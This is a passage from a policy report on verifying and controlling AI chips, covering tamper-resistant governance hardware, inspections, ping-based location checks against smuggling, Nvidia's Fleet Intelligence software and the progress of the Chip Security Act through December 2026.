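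Aarne and Petrie's preferred solution is a new enclosure design that rival states develop together, justifying each choice to one another. If the states cannot cooperate that closely, each of two blocs could build its own guarantee processor to the same specification. All data would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Each bloc could also build one of two nested enclosures. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this duplication might raise the overhead from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost.

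### Time, cost and prototypes

Petrie and Aarne compare several ways of adding flexHEG functions to AI chips:

| Version | Estimated time | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware update | 2–4 years to deployment, if integration is easy | Relies on the physical protection that the chip already has |
| Retrofitted components | 2–4 years to deployment, if integration is easy | An attacker may find them easier to separate from the chip |
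| Integrated hardware | 3.7–7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier development | Needs the chipmaker's help and cannot reach existing chips |

The time estimate for integrated hardware combines the one to four years needed to change all the leading designs with the 2.7 to 3.9 years it takes for older chips to stop being useful at the frontier. This period begins only when manufacturers start serious work.

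Petrie and Aarne estimate that a major research effort outside the chip companies would cost $10 million to $100 million, but they don't give separate figures for each version. Their estimates for the effort's four component projects add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining the results into a working system. They guess that AI developers would tolerate extra costs of 1–2% in typical conditions, 5% if regulations required the device, and 20% with high-level political support.

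They wanted flexHEGs to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. Counted from the report's date of April 2025, even the faster estimate falls between 2027 and 2029. The hope in the 2024 memo was for compelling prototypes of the whole system by the end of 2025.

Petrie and colleagues' interim report of August 2024 described work on a proof of concept made from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit. They did not intend it to meet all their security requirements. Petrie and Aarne later mentioned a prototype that takes high-resolution measurements of power use. Such a device can test ways of recognising workloads, but it does not show whether a sealed enclosure can protect a hot data-centre chip from attack by a state.

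The survey, which Petrie also co-wrote and which cites the interim report, is less ambitious. It describes separate tools for different questions, and a regulator could adopt one tool without the others. Both projects present retrofits as valuable, but Petrie and Aarne want one programmable device that can support many rules and withstand a hostile state. This makes flexHEG more adaptable, but a single flaw could undermine every rule the device enforces.

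### Privacy and abuse of power

A device that can stop a chip from running would give considerable power to whoever writes its rules. O'Gara and colleagues expect such proposals to meet the same scepticism as the Clipper chip, which the US government defended as a tool against terrorism. They also warn that leaks from a monitoring system could speed up an AI race by showing competitors each other's advances. But governments already have many other ways to carry out digital surveillance, and the survey leaves open how much these mechanisms would add.

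FlexHEG's designers have three main replies. The first is that the device can check rules locally, so it does not have to send a developer's data to a regulator. In the 2024 design, an owner would review any information before it left the device. This protects secrets but does not limit control, because a chip can enforce an oppressive rule without reporting to anyone.

Second, anyone could examine the open-source design for back doors. Inspectors would also need to scan randomly chosen chips to confirm that the factory had followed the design.

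The third reply is that several states would have to approve each rule. That would stop one government from using the device for its own political ends, but it would not protect a country or company that the approving states had agreed to restrict. The interim report also suggests letting owners always return to a permanent set of minimal rules, such as a limit on cluster size. Petrie and Aarne point out that if someone found a security flaw in those permanent rules, nobody could fix it without the owners' cooperation.

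The privacy case has also weakened since 2024. The original memo promised that flexHEGs would remove the need for central chip registries, location tracking and human inspections. By April 2025, Petrie and colleagues had concluded that early versions could not achieve this, because a chip cannot observe its user's intentions and nobody could justify fully trusting an untested device. Early flexHEGs would probably need occasional inspections, which require a register of owners and locations. Restricting what future updates could contain would also be very difficult.

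Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a global system for controlling compute would have "significant potential for abuse". They argue that major states would accept one only if they believed AI could be as dangerous as nuclear technology, in which case they would probably attempt some oversight anyway. The mildest option is a flexHEG that verifies claims but enforces nothing. A government could still order companies to report, but it would gain no new ability to shut down their chips.

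### Checking from outside the chip

States could also rely on inspections and on separate verification hardware in data centres. Inspectors might compare a developer's records with measurements of power use and network traffic, or ask the developer to explain snapshots of a model taken during training. This approach would require fewer changes to the chips, and inspectors could start sooner. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative examined it in 2025, a year after Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart's survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute of ways to verify international AI agreements.

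The main drawback of checking a training run by hand is that it may expose the methods a developer most wants to protect. It also takes skilled engineers a long time. Petrie and colleagues suggest that an inspector could study the records in a controlled room and leave with only what they could remember, but even that might reveal too much for a military laboratory to accept. A flexHEG could instead check the details inside the device and release only the conclusion. Petrie and colleagues concede that simpler methods could make flexHEGs unnecessary if the main states trusted each other enough to accept weaker security or less privacy.

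The two approaches overlap in practice. Petrie and Aarne's first project would protect existing data centres with seals, locks and cameras, and they think it could produce usable results in one to three years. Attackers have reportedly defeated some of the seals used in nuclear monitoring, but Petrie and Aarne expect it would be much harder to defeat seals across a large share of a data centre's chips without being noticed.

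Neither approach can check a data centre that inspectors do not know about. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose that an international body oversee chip production and register the relevant chips, and that national intelligence agencies search for undeclared sites.

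## Location verification from proposal to legislation, 2024 to December 2026

Location verification, the remaining mechanism in the survey, checks where a chip is rather than what it is doing. O'Gara and colleagues present it mainly as an aid to export controls that would let owners show at low cost that they still had the chips they had bought, so that officials could concentrate on owners who could not. Governments and chipmakers have taken it further than the other three mechanisms, largely because of chip smuggling.

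AI chips rarely go straight from designer to user. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and someone could divert it at each sale, Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026). Tavenner cites one estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. The figure is very uncertain because prosecutors and journalists have exposed just over ten schemes, and researchers have to guess how many they missed.

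The routes are better documented. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and trade data to trace purchases by universities, shipments through Southeast Asia and the ownership of a $4.6 billion chip importer. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that the company had obeyed the export rules.

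### How a round trip limits distance

In ping-based location verification, a landmark server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns it, and the server times the round trip. The number must be new each time, or the owner could collect signed replies in advance and have a computer near the landmark send them back.

Since no signal travels faster than light, the time puts a ceiling on the distance:

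d ≤ c·t/2

Here *d* is the distance from landmark to chip, *c* is the speed of light (about 300 km per millisecond) and *t* is the round-trip time. Dividing by two accounts for the signal going there and back. A reply after 20 milliseconds puts the chip within 3,000 km of the landmark. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of *c*, so the limit falls to 2,000 km if the signal travelled only through fibre. A verifier can rely on the smaller figure only if the owner has no faster link, such as a microwave link, whose signals cross open air at almost *c*.

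The measured time also includes the chip's signing time. Each millisecond of signing adds 150 km to the maximum distance calculated at light speed. The verifier can safely subtract only the shortest time in which the chip could sign. If it subtracts more, a chip that signs quickly could be farther away than the result suggests.

Each additional landmark adds another circle, and the chip must lie where all the circles overlap. Singapore and Bangkok are about 1,430 km apart. If measurements from a landmark in each city place a chip within 1,000 km of each, the overlap is a lens about 570 km wide and 1,400 km long, with less than a fifth of the area of either circle.

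For export controls, one landmark close to the approved site may be enough. Shenzhen is roughly 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there could not answer a Singapore landmark in less than 17 milliseconds. A reply in 5 milliseconds rules out Shenzhen, but a chip that replies in 40 milliseconds could be in Shenzhen or in Singapore behind a congested network. An owner can slow a reply down, but that only enlarges the circle in which the chip could be. The method therefore lets an honest owner prove that a chip is nearby, but it cannot by itself prove that a chip has gone to China.

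Internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues, so limits based on the speed of light are often much looser than they need to be. A verifier can narrow the area by timing signals between machines in known places, called landmarks, to learn how far signals typically travel in a given time. If they typically cover 100 km per millisecond, a 20-millisecond round trip suggests a distance of 1,000 km. But a machine on an unusually direct fibre line could be 2,000 km away and produce the same result. Some of these methods also treat a longer delay as evidence of greater distance, so an owner can shift the estimated position by delaying replies to selected landmarks. These estimates can help an inspector decide where to look, but they are weaker evidence than the light-speed limit.

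Both approaches require the key to stay inside the chip. If a smuggler copied it to an ordinary computer in Singapore, that computer could answer every challenge while the chip worked in Shenzhen. Each chip has its own key, so someone diverting thousands of chips would have to extract thousands of keys. The price of the chips gives some idea of what a smuggler could afford to spend on extraction. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* recounts a Bloomberg report on a deal that moved more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. That is about $37,000 a chip. Such a trade would remain profitable if extracting each key cost a few hundred dollars, but not if it cost tens of thousands.

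GPS is more precise, but the owner controls the signals that reach the receiver. A small transmitter beside the chip can imitate satellite signals and make the receiver calculate a false position. Satellite signals are also weak inside buildings, so many data centres would need an outdoor antenna, which the owner would also control.

Chips kept offline cannot respond to location checks. A chip that does not respond might be broken, in storage, inside a secure facility with no internet connection, or held by a smuggler. A regulator could send an inspector after a long period without a response, but only if it knew which chip should have responded and who was responsible for it.

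### Cost and limits

Asher Brass and Onni Aarne compared methods in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). They considered timed replies the most promising because they are hard to fake and precise enough for export controls. Their main finding was that a software-only version seemed "both feasible and relatively cheap" to put on chips in the near future. They recommended combining it with a central register of chips, which would also help with chips that do not reply.

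Two years later, Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen were more guarded in CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026). They judged that governments could deploy location verification at a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and that it would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. They also wrote that its shortcomings were significant and had received too little attention.

The CSET team asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They considered inspections (in person, by video and by mail), inventory software, and electronic ways to locate a chip, such as GPS or the networks it connects to. Only pings and physical inspections met all four criteria. The others failed on security, and some also failed on accuracy or verifiability.

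To compare the two that passed, the team simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions. Feldgoise told Tavenner that inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. This is a strong result for relative cost, though it comes from a model rather than a trial with real smugglers. Inspectors would still be needed, because a late or missing reply to a ping is only a lead, and CSET would send people to follow it up.

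CSET expects an accuracy of about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026). Light in fibre covers that distance and back in about a third of a millisecond, so even a very small unexplained delay throws off the measurement. An accuracy of 20 miles is more than enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to reliably distinguish two neighbouring data centres.

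Remote access is a more serious gap. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet, and location verification will correctly show that the chips are in Malaysia. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* similarly objects that a chip in Singapore might be running ordinary cloud services for an American company or might belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. Distinguishing these cases requires information about the customer, such as a cloud company's records.

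The same article argues, less persuasively, that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale, but export enforcement does not need real-time tracking. If a million chips each answered one challenge a week from each landmark, each landmark would receive fewer than two replies a second. The administrative work of keeping track of where each chip is meant to be as it changes owners is harder.

CSET would give that job to a single body: the chip designers, a trusted third party, or the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces US export controls. It recommends that an independent operator certified by BIS run the landmark servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. At first, companies could choose any method that met the four criteria. After a testing period, BIS could require the best one or leave the choice open.

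### The Chip Security Act and the quarrel over back doors

In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act. The bill would have required high-performance AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* lists periodic location checks through a server as one possible mechanism. The bill would also have required exporters to report credible evidence that someone had diverted a chip or tampered with it.

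Supporters argued that BIS had few staff for a supply chain that ran through many countries, and that location checks would show its investigators where to start. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring location verification to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern.

US officials had already hidden tracking devices in some chip shipments that they thought smugglers might divert, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). This method is cruder than verifying the location of the chips themselves, because a device can track a crate to a warehouse but can't track the chips after someone unpacks them.

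China objected to tracking inside chips. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a less powerful chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and referred to American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. In August its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a built-in kill switch would help hackers and hostile governments, and cited the Clipper chip as a warning.

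In a ping check, the chip signs a number and the verifier learns roughly how far away the chip is. This needs neither a back door nor a kill switch, but Chinese buyers had some reason to see it as a first step toward further controls. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that location evidence could lead to "deactivating" chips found in countries under export controls. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who backs the House version of the Act, has also called for chips that will not start without a valid licence.

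The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, opposed the bill. CSIS asks whether controls inside the product would damage confidence in American technology, and whether they can replace proper enforcement by institutions. The best commercial argument against the bill is that foreign customers who fear Washington may one day do more than locate a chip can look for another supplier. But American firms would also lose customers under wider export bans.

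### Nvidia's own software

In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional monitoring software for data-centre operators that could also help establish where their chips were. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the product, Fleet Intelligence, uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are at authorised sites. With it, Nvidia could offer evidence of location while still opposing compulsory hardware controls.

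Nvidia partly gave up the voluntary approach on 30 November 2026, when it announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. It said Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 chips. It did not give a starting date or explain what would happen to a company that refused.

The figure shows that location software can run on a large commercial fleet, but not that it catches smugglers, because the 100,000 chips belong to operators who installed it and smugglers have good reason not to. The new requirement should help with companies that want to keep buying from Nvidia. Older chips such as the H100 remain a problem because, according to Voltgrid News, Nvidia supports the signed reports only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations.

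Who controls the evidence is also unsettled. Nvidia describes Fleet Intelligence as a tool that customers use to verify the location of their own products for BIS audits. If the customer collects the data and Nvidia supplies the software, neither is the independent operator that CSET recommends. Signatures can make it hard for the customer to alter a result, but a regulator would still depend on Nvidia, which loses sales when it identifies a customer as a smuggler.

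### Into the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. It gives the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a security mechanism for covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism must make it possible to reliably verify whether a chip has been illegally diverted, but only "to the maximum extent practicable" and with techniques that are feasible on the date of enactment. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the May 2025 version set shorter deadlines.

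The committee's definition of a mechanism is broader than the chip-tracking requirement that news reports on the Act often describe. A mechanism may be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. The Commerce Department would choose among about four options, one of which is periodic audits at the buyer's site, so Congress could pass this text without any chip ever being required to respond to a location ping.

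Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, sees a weakness in the word "periodic". If owners know when the auditors are coming, they can hide incriminating equipment first. The text allows surprise visits but does not require them. The text also does little about chips already abroad, because the duty applies when someone exports or transfers a chip, and smugglers will not come forward for a check at that point.

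The one-year deadline looks achievable for some methods. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar describes a range of checks that governments could introduce in about a year. According to Newsroom America's summary of a November 2026 MIT Technology Review report, Nvidia privately told Foster that the requirements were technically doable. If Foster's account is right, it undercuts the claim that tracking is impossible, but it does not address the industry's worries about trust and cost.

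By then the Act was part of a larger fight over chip sales to China. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to put three export-control measures, apparently including the Chip Security Act, into the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). Support in Congress grew in November after reports of a relationship between Huang and a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. Lawmakers were pressing at least four chip-export bills, according to the Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

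Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills on 3 December, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reported the next day that Scott's approval was the last needed to attach three of the bills to the defence bill. The main one, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

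The Chip Security Act is probably another of the three. It seems to have been in the July group, and on 18 November Rehman described it as still under negotiation for the defence bill. But at least four bills were in contention, so its place was not certain. As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the final text of the defence bill, and Congress had not passed it. If the act becomes law before the new year with the committee's deadline unchanged, the Commerce Department will have until late 2027 to decide whether exporters must use pings, inspections or something else.
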